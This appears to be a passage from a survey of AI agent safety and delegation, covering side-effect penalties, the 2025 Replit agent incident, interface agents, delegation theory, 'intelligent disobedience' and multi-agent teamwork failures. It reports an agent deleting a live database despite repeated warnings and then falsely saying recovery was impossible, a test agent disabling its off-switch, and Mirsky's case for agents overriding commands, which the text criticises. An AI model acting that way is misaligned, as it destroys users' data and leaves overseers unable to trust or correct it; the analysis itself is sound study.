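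Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with attainable rewards, in a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things it might have to do. The penalty for an action is

Σ |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(doing nothing)|,

where *Q*ᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect to collect under auxiliary function *i* afterwards. The agent divides this by the total it could expect after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts it from the reward for its task. For instance, suppose two auxiliary values are 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and 4 and 7 if it acts. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7, and the total is 16. With λ at 0.67, the value used in most of the tests, the agent loses about 0.29.

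The auxiliary functions can be random. In small grid worlds, five random ones were enough for an agent to avoid an irreversible side effect that nobody had described to it. This is the strongest evidence that a list is unnecessary, although each grid contained only a handful of objects.

The method counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off gains the ability to do many things. Even so, the simplest version disabled its off-switch in the tests. It looked only one step ahead, and after one step of doing nothing it could still have disabled the switch, so the two choices seemed almost equal. In an example by Turner and colleagues, with future rewards weighted as they were in the tests, the penalty is 1 when it should be 250. They suggested looking further ahead, which requires a model of the environment.

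Later versions changed what the penalty measures and how strongly it applies. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards the agent for remaining able to perform future tasks, without giving it a reason to interfere with other changes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows other scoring methods in place of *Q*-values, adjusts λ while the agent runs, and guarantees a limit on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. That limit would be useful for a robot that sometimes scratches furniture, but it isn't enough to protect a user's only copy of a thesis, which must never be deleted.

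A general penalty also has trouble distinguishing valuable things from worthless ones. If the softbot cannot recreate a temporary file, deleting it makes some states unreachable, just as deleting the thesis does. An average over all states gives no special weight to the states that contain the thesis. The 1994 list can protect documents and ignore temporary files if someone thought to write it that way.

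Experiments by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, suggest the same conclusion. In 2022 they brought the problem back to classical planning, where they thought researchers had overlooked it, but they did not cite Weld and Etzioni. In one test, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it crosses, which blocks the way for a beaver and a raccoon.

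| How the truck plans | Unrequested changes | Animal goals blocked, out of three | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only its own goal | 17 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Makes as few unrequested changes as possible | 13 | 3 | 20.2 |
| Keeps as many animal goals possible as it can | not reported | 1 | 38.0 |

Making fewer changes did not help the animals at all. The truck needed a list of the goals the animals might have, which brought back the list of constraints in another form. Klassen and colleagues also object to measuring only the agent's own abilities. For example, a tall robot can still reach a tool it has put on a high shelf, but a shorter robot cannot.

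Planning researchers also still use explicit constraints. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, developed planners that learn during the search which states inevitably lead to a forbidden condition. This helps with the long searches that worried Weld and Etzioni.

### A deleted database in 2025

In July 2025 an agent did something very similar to what the imaginary softbot had done. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), during a freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

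According to SaaStr's account, Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. The agent had direct access to the live database and ran the destructive commands after its queries returned no results. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked, but that explanation was generated after the event and is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Most of these details come from Lemkin, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

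With small changes, the softbot's constraint could require every record to be either backed up or still in the database. But this version might have allowed the deletion, because the data turned out to be recoverable. Lemkin needed a stricter constraint that protected every live record. A 1994 planner with that constraint would have tested the delete command and found a violation. It would have had to refuse the command, because the records existed at the start, the deletion was unconditional and a backup would not have helped. Repeating the warning eleven times would not have changed this result. For the language model, the warnings were text that influenced its next action, and no separate test checked that action before it was carried out on the database.

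Such a test would still have needed an accurate description of the system. Lemkin had not realised that the version he was testing and the live application shared one database. If he had written constraints to protect live records, but the agent's model listed this database as test data, the planner would have allowed the deletion. The test would also have needed a list of everything each command changes. Such a list can be written for `rm`, but a coding agent can write and run a new program, and no general method can predict everything an arbitrary program will do.

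A `restore` constraint would probably have failed too. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. A planner cannot use a rollback command without a description of it, so it would have abandoned the goal of restoring the records. Neither constraint covers the false statement about recovery, because both protect the state of the world and not the accuracy of what an agent tells its user.

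The general penalties would have needed the same missing information. An agent that wrongly classes the records as recoverable would count deleting them as a small disruption.

Replit's main remedy was to change what the agent could reach. The agent's sessions now use a development database, and the published application uses a separate one. This is regimentation, in the terms used for electronic institutions, and it works without any definition of harm. The remedy also supports the argument that safety depends on the people who deploy an agent, since the company had chosen the configuration that exposed the data. The agent can still wreck the development database, but Replit's *Data recovery* describes how to return that database to an earlier checkpoint and how to restore live data to a chosen time. Weld and Etzioni had noticed that it is easier for an agent to be tidy where people have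 made commands reversible.

Masad also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that they would enforce a true freeze while the agent was working. Lemkin did not reject such agents, although Weld and Etzioni might have expected him to. He told Fortune that they would eventually be ready for commercial use, and that next time he would check what the agent told him.

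## Handing work to an assistant: interface agents and the theory of delegation

Weld and Etzioni's softbot acted only on orders, but Pattie Maes, at the MIT Media Laboratory, wanted agents that would start work unprompted. Her group built interface agents, which help a person use a program such as a mail reader or calendar and learn what to do by watching that person use it. Such an agent needs a way to decide when it has seen enough to act, and its user needs a reason to let it act.

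### How the mail agent decided when to act

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described two prototypes, one for mail and one for scheduling meetings. Designers had already tried two ways of giving agents knowledge. Users could write rules, which took more insight and effort than most of them could offer. Or engineers could enter a large store of facts about the application and its users, but these took a huge amount of work to enter and could not adapt when a user's habits changed. Maes and Kozierok's agents started with very little knowledge. Each time the user dealt with a message, the mail agent stored a description of it, including the sender and subject-line keywords, along with what the user did.

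When a new message arrived, the agent calculated its distance from each stored message. A feature such as the sender counted for more in this calculation if it had predicted the user's past actions well. The agent then took the closest few messages, for example five, and added 1 divided by each message's distance to the total for the action the user had taken on it. It predicted the action with the highest total.

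The agent also calculated its confidence in the prediction:

confidence = [1 − (*d*ₚ/*n*ₚ) ÷ (*d*ₒ/*n*ₒ)] × *n*/*N*

Here *N* is the number of closest cases considered, and *n* is the number of those that are reasonably similar to the new message. Of those *n* cases, *n*ₚ match the prediction and *n*ₒ do not. The distance to the nearest matching case is *d*ₚ, and the distance to the nearest contrary case is *d*ₒ.

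Suppose the agent looks at five past messages. The user filed three of them in a conference folder, the nearest at a distance of 0.4, and deleted one at a distance of 0.8. The fifth is too different to count. The first factor is 1 − (0.4/3) ÷ 0.8, or 0.83, and multiplying by 4/5 gives a confidence of 0.67. If only one of the five messages is similar enough to count, there is no contrary case and the first factor is 1. But *n*/*N* is then one-fifth, so the confidence is 0.2.

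The user set two thresholds for the agent's confidence. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested an action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and recorded what it had done in a report the user could read at any time. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, the agent with one example would do nothing, and the agent with a confidence of 0.67 would suggest the conference folder. After more similar messages, its confidence might pass 0.8, and it would start filing them by itself. Each type of action had its own thresholds, so a user could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse.

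Maes and Kozierok tested seven scheduling agents with simulated users on several months' worth of meeting problems. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions. Confidence was high for most of the correct predictions and low for almost all the wrong ones. A do-it threshold cannot stop an agent from acting on a wrong prediction made with high confidence. They expected real people to be less consistent than simulated users and the agents to learn more slowly from them. They had only just begun trying the scheduling agent on colleagues in their own office.

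In her 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, Maes named competence and trust as the two problems in building such agents. According to *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on the article, competence concerns how an agent acquires the knowledge to decide when to help, what to help with and how, while trust concerns how to make sure the user feels comfortable delegating to it. An agent that experts have filled with knowledge may be competent from the first day without being trusted, because its user has no idea how it works or where its limits are. An agent that learns slowly gives the user time to see how it makes decisions, and it can justify a suggestion by pointing to an earlier message that the user treated in the same way.

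"Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time," Maes said in 1995, in a remark that Elon University has preserved. Yet she also wanted agents to learn faster, so she let them consult other users' agents. An agent could learn from them that messages from mailing lists matter less than personal mail. This makes the agent useful sooner, but it gives the user less time to watch it learn. The agent also can't use the user's own past choices to explain what it does if the example came from somebody else.

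### The debate with Ben Shneiderman

Maes and Kozierok conceded in 1993 that a sophisticated agent introduced all at once would leave users feeling that they had lost control and understanding. They credited this point to Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982. In a direct manipulation interface, the user points at objects on the screen, sees the result immediately and can reverse it. Maes and Shneiderman debated agents and direct manipulation at two conferences in early 1997. In a press release, ACM (1997), the computing society behind one of the conferences, summarised Shneiderman's position that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment, and get both by doing the work directly.

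*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Shneiderman's best evidence for his side was a chart of 4,700 young offenders, which plotted their ages against the number of days officials took to decide on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and the chart clearly showed that many cases had taken far longer. His team first took some odd lines in the chart for a bug, but the lines turned out to represent groups of young people whom the police had brought in on the same day on drug charges. The team could not have told an agent to look for this pattern, because nobody had thought of it.

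Maes replied that he had chosen examples with well-organised data and professional users. Her own users might spend a couple of hours a week on the Web, which changed constantly and was too big to fit on one screen. They also had more to keep track of than they could attend to. Her group's Kasbah agents traded second-hand goods for people at MIT. An owner could tell an agent to sell a CD within two months, ask $12 at first, accept no less than $9 and hold out on the price until near the end. A person could do this by hand, but might not think ten dollars worth the time. Maes compared it to repairing a car, which she would not want to do herself however good the engine's interface was.

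Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less about predictability than the title of their debate suggests. When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman said that people in an emergency can only do what they have rehearsed, and that they switch off automatic systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. Maes did not dispute this, and said she had deliberately worked on tasks where mistakes did little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. If an agent recommends a dull web page, for example, the user loses a few seconds.

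Responsibility was harder to settle. Shneiderman objected to talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" because it encouraged people to blame the computer when the fault lay with its programmers or operators. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, and did not see why agents differed from other software in this respect. Her answer suits Kasbah, where the owner sets the lowest price and can be held responsible for it, but it suits the mail agent less well. If that agent files an urgent message where nobody reads it, it is following a rule that nobody wrote, because the programmer wrote only a formula for comparing messages and the user chose only a threshold.

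A minor accident at the second debate illustrated the problem. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was taking photographs with it at the time, and almost all of them came out blurred because he did not know that the camera focused on whatever was at the centre of the frame. Shneiderman later put part of the blame on the photographer and part on the manufacturer, and he also blamed himself for not explaining the camera properly.

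By the end, Maes and Shneiderman had each changed position. Maes's 1993 agents had appeared as a cartoon face in the corner of the screen that looked surprised when the user rejected a suggestion. In 1997 she agreed that the most successful agents were practically invisible, and said that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted software that adapted below the surface, as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. He wanted studies of real people doing real tasks, and complained that the organisers of the Autonomous Agents conference had refused to include the supervision of agents as a topic. Resolving their disagreement required an experiment in which people did the same task with and without an agent, but neither of them presented one.

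### Feeling in control, and shrinking to fit the agent

The psychologist Donald Norman thought the main difficulties with agents would be social. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Norman (1994) argued that engineers had to make sure the system really was under control and also reassure the user that it was, two requirements that the debate had mostly treated as one. He wrote that users should be able to find out what an agent had done for them, trace the sequence of its actions and undo any they disliked, and that an agent should take no expensive action without explicit permission. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide all this.

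Norman expected people to want a full report at first and to find it annoying once they trusted the agent. They would still want the report to exist, just as they want bank statements even though they rarely find errors in them. This is a sensible prediction about comfort, but the behavior it describes is a safety risk, because people will read fewer reports as their trust grows, whether or not the agent has become more reliable. Norman also warned that giving an agent a human face leads users to expect human understanding.

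He had seen a demonstration in which an incoming email contained an agent that asked permission to search the recipient's address book and send the results back. The demonstration was harmless, but the agent could have described one action in its request and performed another, and asking permission would not have protected the user.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, rejected intelligent agents altogether, calling them "both wrong and evil" in *Agents of Alienation*. In another essay, *My Problem with Agents*, he feared they would do to the Web what commercials had done to television. His central objection was that an agent can only work from a crude model of its user. He argued that people then lower themselves to the agent's level by simplifying their lives and tastes to fit the model, and take the better fit as a sign that the agent is clever.

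Maes took Lanier to be claiming that agents make people dumb. She replied that she would never learn to repair her car, but could learn something else. This addresses lost skills, whereas Lanier's objection was that people would change their behaviour to suit the agent, which a driver who hires a mechanic does not have to do. The mail agent learns only from repetitive behaviour, so a user tired of wrong suggestions could improve them by handling mail more mechanically. Tests with simulated users cannot show whether real people do this, so Lanier's objection remained a plausible guess.

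### Horvitz's rule for acting without being asked

At Microsoft Research, Eric Horvitz (1999) worked on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the program can take the next step. His test system, LookOut, added automated scheduling to Microsoft Outlook, so that a user reading a message about a meeting did not have to open the calendar and enter the details. One of his principles was that an agent should have the manners people expect of a helpful assistant. Another gave a way to calculate the threshold for acting, which Maes had left for the user to set.

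The calculation uses the probability *p* that the user has a certain goal, such as scheduling a meeting. It also uses a utility for each outcome, a number for how good that outcome is for the user. The following numbers are illustrative.

| | The user wants a meeting scheduled | The user does not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent schedules it | 1 | 0 |
| The agent does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Doing nothing when the user wanted a meeting still scores 0.4, because the user can schedule it by hand. If *p* is the probability that the user wants a meeting, the expected utility of acting is 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), or *p*. The expected utility of doing nothing is 0.4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 0.6*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 1/1.6 = 0.625, a threshold Horvitz calls *p*\*, and the agent should act only when *p* is higher. For example, acting is worth 0.70 and doing nothing 0.58 when *p* is 0.7, but acting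 is worth 0.50 and doing nothing 0.70 when *p* is 0.5.

The threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the agent were sending invitations to clients instead of making a private calendar entry, a mistake might be worth −2 instead of 0, and *p*\* would rise to 0.83.

The agent can also ask the user whether to schedule the meeting. Suppose asking has a value of 0.9 if the user wants the meeting, because it is scheduled after only a short delay, and 0.7 if the user doesn't, because the question is a nuisance. The agent should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the meeting is below 0.375, ask if it is between 0.375 and 0.875, and act if it is higher. These two thresholds serve the same purpose as Maes's "tell-me" and "do-it" settings, but they are derived from the value of each outcome to the user.

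Someone still has to supply the utilities, and few people can assign a number, such as 0.3, to the disutility of an unwanted question. The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. An agent that overestimates how often its user wants meetings will interrupt too much, even if it follows the rule correctly.

### What it means to delegate

Horvitz's calculation determines whether an assistant should help, but a helpful assistant may do more than its user asked, or do something else. In 1998 Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council, published a theory of delegation that covers these cases. They first considered what a person has done to bring about their reliance on the agent.

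In weak delegation, one party relies on something another will do anyway. A manager who knows that a colleague's agent posts the minutes every Friday may plan her afternoon around them without telling anyone. In mild delegation, she acts to bring about what she wants but still makes no agreement, for example by putting her own notes in the folder the agent works from so that it will write them up. In strong delegation, she asks for the minutes and the agent accepts the task. Only strong delegation involves a commitment to deliver, so if she has been relying on the minutes silently and the colleague changes the schedule, nobody has a reason to warn her.

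A learning assistant can gradually lead its user into weak delegation. People who stop checking a folder because the mail agent has handled it well for months now rely on the agent, even though they never decided to hand the folder over.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also classified how the agent responds to delegation. Suppose the manager tells her agent to email a budget spreadsheet to a committee at five o'clock, and the agent notices that one sheet lists the salaries of named employees.

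| Kind of help | Definition | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Does exactly what the user delegated | Sends the whole file at five |
| Over-help | Does what the user delegated and more | Sends the whole file and books a room to discuss it |
| Critical help | Achieves the result by a different action | Sends a copy without the salary sheet |

They had another category, hyper-critical help, in which an agent drops both the action and its result to serve an interest the user has not expressed. Here the agent would send nothing, on the assumption that confidentiality matters more to the manager than the committee's meeting.

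Critical help looks best if the manager had forgotten about the salary sheet, in which case most human assistants would probably also leave it out. But if the committee is meeting to set salaries, the agent has removed the one sheet the committee needed. The agent acts the same way in both cases, and the classification cannot settle whether it is right about the result the manager wanted. If she had said only that the committee should have the budget figures, choosing which sheets to send would have been part of the agent's job, and leaving one out would not have departed from her instructions.

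Horvitz's rule fills part of this gap. Suppose the agent estimates a probability of 0.7 that the manager would want the sheet removed. With the utilities used above, removing it is worth 0.70, sending the file as instructed 0.58 and asking her 0.84, so the agent should ask. If she is on a plane until six, the agent has to choose between the other two. The original utilities no longer fit, because the agent can send a missing sheet later but cannot take back a leaked one. If a leak is worth −2, *p*\* for removing the sheet falls to 0.25. Above that probability, the agent should remove the sheet, even if she more likely than not meant what she said, and tell her and the committee what it left out.

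For Castelfranchi and Falcone, trust is a set of beliefs behind the decision to delegate. The most important are that the other party is able and willing to do the task. For a program, being willing means that it will finish the task and not abandon it for another goal. Trust and delegation can occur separately. The manager may trust her agent completely and still send the email herself, or she may distrust it but use it because she has no time. Ability depends on the task. A year of correctly sent emails is good evidence that the agent can send emails, but very little evidence that it can judge what is confidential.

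They treated control, meaning the ability to monitor the work and step in, as a supplement to trust. Suppose the manager expects her agent to handle seven out of ten difficult emails correctly on its own. If she reads each one before it goes out and catches two-thirds of the mistakes, nine out of ten will be right, and she can delegate work that she would otherwise have kept. But reviewing the emails takes up her attention, which delegation was supposed to save. Control also has to come in time to prevent harm. If the manager relied on a report of completed actions, like the one Maes's agents kept, she would learn of the leak only after it had happened.

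### Assistants that are meant to disobey

More recent research has made some of these departures a design goal. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that artificial teammates should sometimes override instructions, as a guide dog refuses to step into the road when a car is coming. Mirsky uses a five-step model developed earlier with Peter Stone. The agent starts with standing goals, works out what the person wants now, infers how the person plans to get it, checks whether that plan conflicts with either set of goals, and mediates if it does. Mediation can mean proposing another plan, asking a question or, if necessary, overriding the command.

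In the budget email example, the standing goal might be to protect confidential data and the immediate goal to inform the committee by five. The inferred plan of sending the whole file conflicts with the standing goal. Critical help is then one possible result of mediation. This improves on the 1998 classification in one respect, because the agent has to look for a conflict before it departs from its instructions, and can raise it early. In Mirsky's example, a guide robot could safely make the next turn its handler asks for, but has information that the route ends at a crossing the handler cannot use. The robot should suggest another route straight away.

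The standing goals also change whom the agent serves. Castelfranchi and Falcone's helper departs from its instructions in the interest of the person who gave them. Mirsky's agent has a "persistent mission" that the person instructing it may not have chosen. If the manager's employer set the rule about confidential data, an agent that removes the salary sheet may be protecting the employees from the manager. She could reasonably object if she thought she was using a personal assistant.

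Mirsky grades disobedience on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars. An agent at level 1 offers unrequested support, and one at level 2 can ignore an unsafe instruction. At level 3, it can temporarily take control from a person when it performs better. At level 4, it can break a constraint, as when a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. At level 5, it would reject the mission itself.

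Mirsky applies the lower levels inconsistently. At level 1, a person is supposed to decide whether to accept the agent's help, but the level also includes the Electric Elves, office assistants that could reschedule meetings without explicit approval. A more serious problem is that a robot at level 4 may leave its fenced area whenever it judges the situation exceptional. People usually put a fence around a robot in case its judgement is wrong, and the fence no longer protects against that if the robot can decide to leave. The guide dog is a poor precedent because trainers choose the dangers it learns to refuse and can test it on them.

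Mirsky also applies the idea to language models. In 2025 OpenAI found that a version of ChatGPT had become excessively agreeable, and added checks for this to its testing. Mirsky counts a less agreeable model as disobedient at level 2, since it overrides an implied wish for agreement. This stretches the word "disobedient", because a user who shows a business plan to a chatbot may well want to be told if it is bad, and a model that does so is giving literal help.

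Work on delegation to language-model agents has so far focused more on authority than on judgement. The credentials that Tobin South and colleagues proposed in 2025 record which user authorised an agent and what the agent is authorised to do. In the older terms, they document strong delegation and its limits. A mail service could use one to confirm that the manager's agent may write to the committee, but the check would pass whether the agent sent the whole file or the shortened copy. Credentials also don't cover people who rely on an agent they haven't authorised, like the manager waiting for her colleague's minutes.

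In Replit's planning mode, the agent may propose changes but not make them, which is like setting a "do-it" threshold too high for any level of confidence to reach. Thresholds that depend on confidence are harder to apply to language-model agents. The mail agent had low confidence when it had few examples of its user's choices, so a new agent made no suggestions. A language-model agent can produce a fluent plan for a user it has never worked with, and any confidence figure it generates with the plan may not reflect that inexperience. Maes and Kozierok's other precaution, stricter thresholds for actions that are hard to reverse, avoids this problem if the user or developer sets the thresholds by type of action. For example, the agent may file messages freely but must always ask before deleting one.

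## Teams that broke down: simulated helicopter pilots and the handling of failures

In the mid-1990s, simulated helicopter pilots at the University of Southern California repeatedly got no warning from their teammates when circumstances changed, although their programmers had given them instructions for keeping one another informed. The manager who silently relied on a colleague's minutes had the same problem when the schedule changed. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes these failures and proposes a general remedy.

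### Nine failures

The pilots flew in a commercial simulator for military training, where people and hundreds of programs could take part in the same battle. A company had up to eight attack helicopters, each flown by its own copy of the pilot program. On a typical mission, the company flew to a holding point and waited there while one or two scouts went ahead to look for the enemy. Once the scouts reported, the others flew forward to attack, and then the whole company flew home together.

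Tambe's group had written every coordination instruction by hand. One, for example, required a scout to report to the helicopters waiting behind it. This worked with two or three pilots and few enemy vehicles. When the group added more helicopters, and experienced human pilots began to set the missions, the teams started to break down in demonstrations and exercises.

Tambe lists nine of these failures, four of which ended with helicopters waiting for something that would never happen. In one, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, only the scout survived the flight out, and after scouting the position it waited for a company that no longer existed. A third company waited at the holding point because its orders had not made anyone the scout. The list also includes a commander that broke off the fighting and flew home alone,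 leaving its company at the battle position. One pilot processed its orders before the others did and set off without them. Another destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned an unnecessary detour around it.

The group first wrote more special instructions. But they could write an instruction for a failure only after it had happened, and new failures kept appearing. Tambe traced the problem to each program describing only its own pilot's activities. The programs did not represent "wait while the scouts look ahead" as something the company was doing together, so a pilot could not work out what the loss of the scout meant for the rest of the company.

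### Joint commitments and the STEAM rules

Tambe found a better basis in a theory of teamwork by Philip Cohen, Hector Levesque and colleagues. Cohen and Levesque contrast a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by following signs but are not a team. The drivers in a convoy share a goal, and one who turns off without telling the others lets them down.

The theory defines a joint commitment to a goal *p* by three conditions. First, the members mutually believe that *p* is not yet true, meaning that each believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on. Second, they mutually want *p* to become true. Third, each member must keep pursuing *p* until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. A member that privately discovers one of these may stop pursuing *p*, but must then undertake to make the discovery known to the whole team. The commander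 that flew home had privately concluded that the fight was over. Under a joint commitment, it could have stopped fighting but would still have had to tell the others.

Tambe turned this into STEAM, a set of 283 rules, none specific to helicopters. To start a team plan, the leader broadcasts a request and repeats it if the answers do not arrive in time. The members confirm one by one, and nobody begins until all have confirmed. A pilot that discovers a reason to end the plan must broadcast it, along with any information needed for the next step. For instance, a pilot that sees a tank on the route broadcasts the tank's position and direction so that everyone can avoid it.

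Sending every such message would overload the team, and in hostile territory it could also be dangerous. STEAM therefore weighs the cost of a message, *C*c, against the cost of poor coordination if the others lack the information, *C*mt. If τ is the probability that they lack it, the pilot sends the message only when

τ × *C*mt > *C*c.

Suppose sending a message counts as a loss of 1. If the chance that the others missed passing a landmark in clear weather is 0.1, and the resulting confusion would be a loss of 5, the expected loss from not reporting it is 0.5, so it is hardly worth reporting. In fog the chance might be 0.6, which raises the expected loss to 3, so the pilot reports it. A tank is worth reporting even in clear weather, because a 0.1 chance of losing 50 is an expected loss of 5. These numbers are illustrative, since STEAM used only "low", "medium" and "high".

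The designer also specifies how each team plan depends on its members. A plan may need every role, or just one of several, and one role may depend on another. If a necessary role fails, the whole team makes a new joint commitment to repair the plan. Each member looks for a pilot or subteam that can take over and has no other essential duty. The replacement announces its new role and drops its old one. If there is no replacement, the team gives up the plan together.

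These rules change what happens after the scout crashes. In the hand-written version, the waiting pilots could move forward only when they received the scout's report. Only the scout had the instruction to send it, so after the crash they kept waiting. With STEAM, waiting and scouting are two necessary parts of one team plan. The other pilots observe that the scout's helicopter is gone, infer that nobody is scouting, and conclude that the plan has become impossible. They then look for a replacement. Tambe reports that no repair was possible, so the company returned to base. The mission still failed, but the helicopters did not hover indefinitely. When the orders had only left out the scouting role, a capable subteam volunteered and the mission continued.

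### How well STEAM worked

STEAM addressed all nine failures on Tambe's list, and his teams took part in about ten military exercises, where expert pilots judged them favourably. All 283 of STEAM's rules worked unchanged for transport helicopters and their escorts, in teams of up to sixteen. Simulated footballers could use only 110 of the rules, partly because they could not tell when a teammate had failed, for example in making a pass.

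Tambe tested the communication rule by comparing three versions of a four-helicopter team under six sets of conditions. A "cautious" team always sent a message, a "reckless" team sent one only when the potential harm was high, and a "balanced" team used the full calculation.

| Team | Messages | Result in the attack missions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Varied with visibility, cost and other conditions | Completed the mission under all six |
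| Cautious | 10 to 20 times as many as the balanced team | Completed the mission under all six, but could not run in real time with more than six helicopters |
| Reckless | Fewest | Became stuck on the way or stranded at the battle position |

In one transport mission the reckless team managed with only one or two messages, but it failed when Tambe made the transports arrive late at the meeting point. Sparse communication was therefore adequate as long as nothing unexpected happened, just as the hand-written teams had seemed adequate at first.

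Tambe did not report how often missions succeeded with and without STEAM, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The rules also left some problems open. Members who disagreed with the leader conformed to its choice. Repeating messages helps when a radio is unreliable, but Tambe acknowledged that reaching mutual belief over such a radio is notoriously difficult. His group later used STEAM outside the simulator to coordinate assistants in its own office.

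### Detecting a fault by watching the others

A simulated pilot could not report a failure it had not noticed. In one mission, a scout and two attack helicopters were to fly to a landmark, where the attackers would land while the scout went ahead. A sensor failure kept one attacker from detecting the landmark, so it flew on with the scout towards the enemy. The attacker reported nothing, and the others took its silence to mean that all was well.

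*Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) collected dozens of reports like this from the helicopter and football teams. The agents involved had not detected the problem in any of them, but human observers usually spotted it quickly because one agent was obviously out of step. Kaminka and Tambe gave the agents the same ability, extending an approach from their earlier paper, *What is Wrong With Us?*.

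Each agent watches its teammates, works out which team plans could explain what they are doing, and compares these with its own plan. The faulty attacker is still following "fly the route" when it sees the other attacker land, which fits "wait at the landmark" instead. A pilot starts that plan only after detecting the landmark, so the faulty attacker infers that its teammate has detected it. It can then accept this and land too, or ask.

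Behaviour is often ambiguous, however. The scout flies forward whether or not it has detected the landmark. Kaminka and Tambe therefore tried choosing the explanation in which the team agrees most and, alternatively, the one in which it agrees least. They tested both methods on all eight combinations of working and failed sensors. The pilots were following different plans in six of these and agreed in the other two.

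| Who watches | Explanation preferred | Disagreements detected, out of six | False alarms, out of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | Most agreement | 4 | 0 |
| One attacker | Least agreement | 6 | 2 |
| The scout | Most agreement | 6 | 0 |

An attacker that used both methods could be sure of a failure in four cases and would need to check the other four. Detecting failures was also easier than diagnosing them. In another set of tests, the scout saw two attackers on the ground and correctly detected that they were not following its plan, but it wrongly inferred that headquarters had ordered them to halt. They had actually missed the scout's message.

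Kaminka and Tambe proved that these results hold more generally. Detection is sound if every alarm is real, and complete if no disagreement goes undetected. The proofs assume that the whole team shares each team plan, and that the true explanation is always among those the observer considers. Preferring agreement is then sound, because if the team really agrees, an explanation with full agreement is available and the observer won't choose one that implies a failure. Preferring disagreement is complete, because if the team really disagrees, an explanation with disagreement is available and the observer won't choose one with full agreement. No fixed rule based only on the degree of agreement can give a single observer both guarantees, because the same behaviour may come from a team that agrees or one that does not, and the rule would give the same answer in both cases.

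Several observers can do better. Suppose that for any two plans there is at least one "key agent" that behaves visibly differently in each. If all members watch the key agents and prefer agreement, detection is both sound and complete. The helicopters met this condition:

| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the route | Fly | Flies |
| Wait at the landmark | Land | Flies |
| Halt on orders | Land | Lands |
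| Join the scout | Fly | Lands |

No two rows are the same, so whenever two pilots follow different plans, at least one pilot's behavior doesn't fit a teammate's plan. Designers can check before a mission whether any two plans look alike, and require a message where they do.

The guarantee covers only disagreement between teammates. If all three sensors fail, the whole team flies past the landmark and no alarm goes off. There is also no alarm if a scout searches forever for an enemy who isn't there while the attackers wait as planned. In a preliminary count, Kaminka and Tambe found that more than 30 per cent of reported failures involved a breakdown between teammates, so comparing teammates might miss many of the rest.

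Observation can partly replace communication. In simulated football matches, Kaminka and Tambe measured how long players took to agree on a new plan. The 1997 team's goalkeeping group took an average of 33 time steps without messages and 6 with them. The 1998 team, whose players monitored the field better, took 13 without messages and 4 with them. Losing communication significantly worsened the older team's match results but not the newer team's.

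### Agents written by strangers

The simulated pilots could interpret one another's behaviour because one group had written all their plans. In an open system, where strangers write the agents, an agent may not know what a teammate's plans look like, and the teammate may lie. Klein and Dellarocas (2000), in *Domain-Independent Exception Handling Services That Increase Robustness in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for methods that work without access to an agent's internals.

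The Contract Net is an early protocol in which agents bid for one another's tasks. If a subcontractor crashes, its customer never receives the result. Any agents working for the subcontractor carry on with tasks that nobody needs, and the directory of available agents still lists the crashed one. A fraudulent agent can win every task by promising to finish instantly. Even honest agents can fill the system with long, unimportant jobs just before an urgent one arrives.

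In what Klein and Dellarocas call the "survivalist" approach, every agent protects itself. Typically, a customer sets a deadline for a task and announces the task again if the deadline passes. This approach needs no central service, but every programmer has to anticipate every failure, and much of each agent's code deals with rare events. An individual agent also can't see that the whole system is clogged, and has no authority to remove a fraudulent agent.

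Its worst weakness appears in long chains of subcontractors. When an agent at the bottom stops working, its customer waits for the deadline and then starts again. By then the customer is late too, so the agent above it also gives up and starts again, and so on up the chain. One such failure can double the time the whole job takes.

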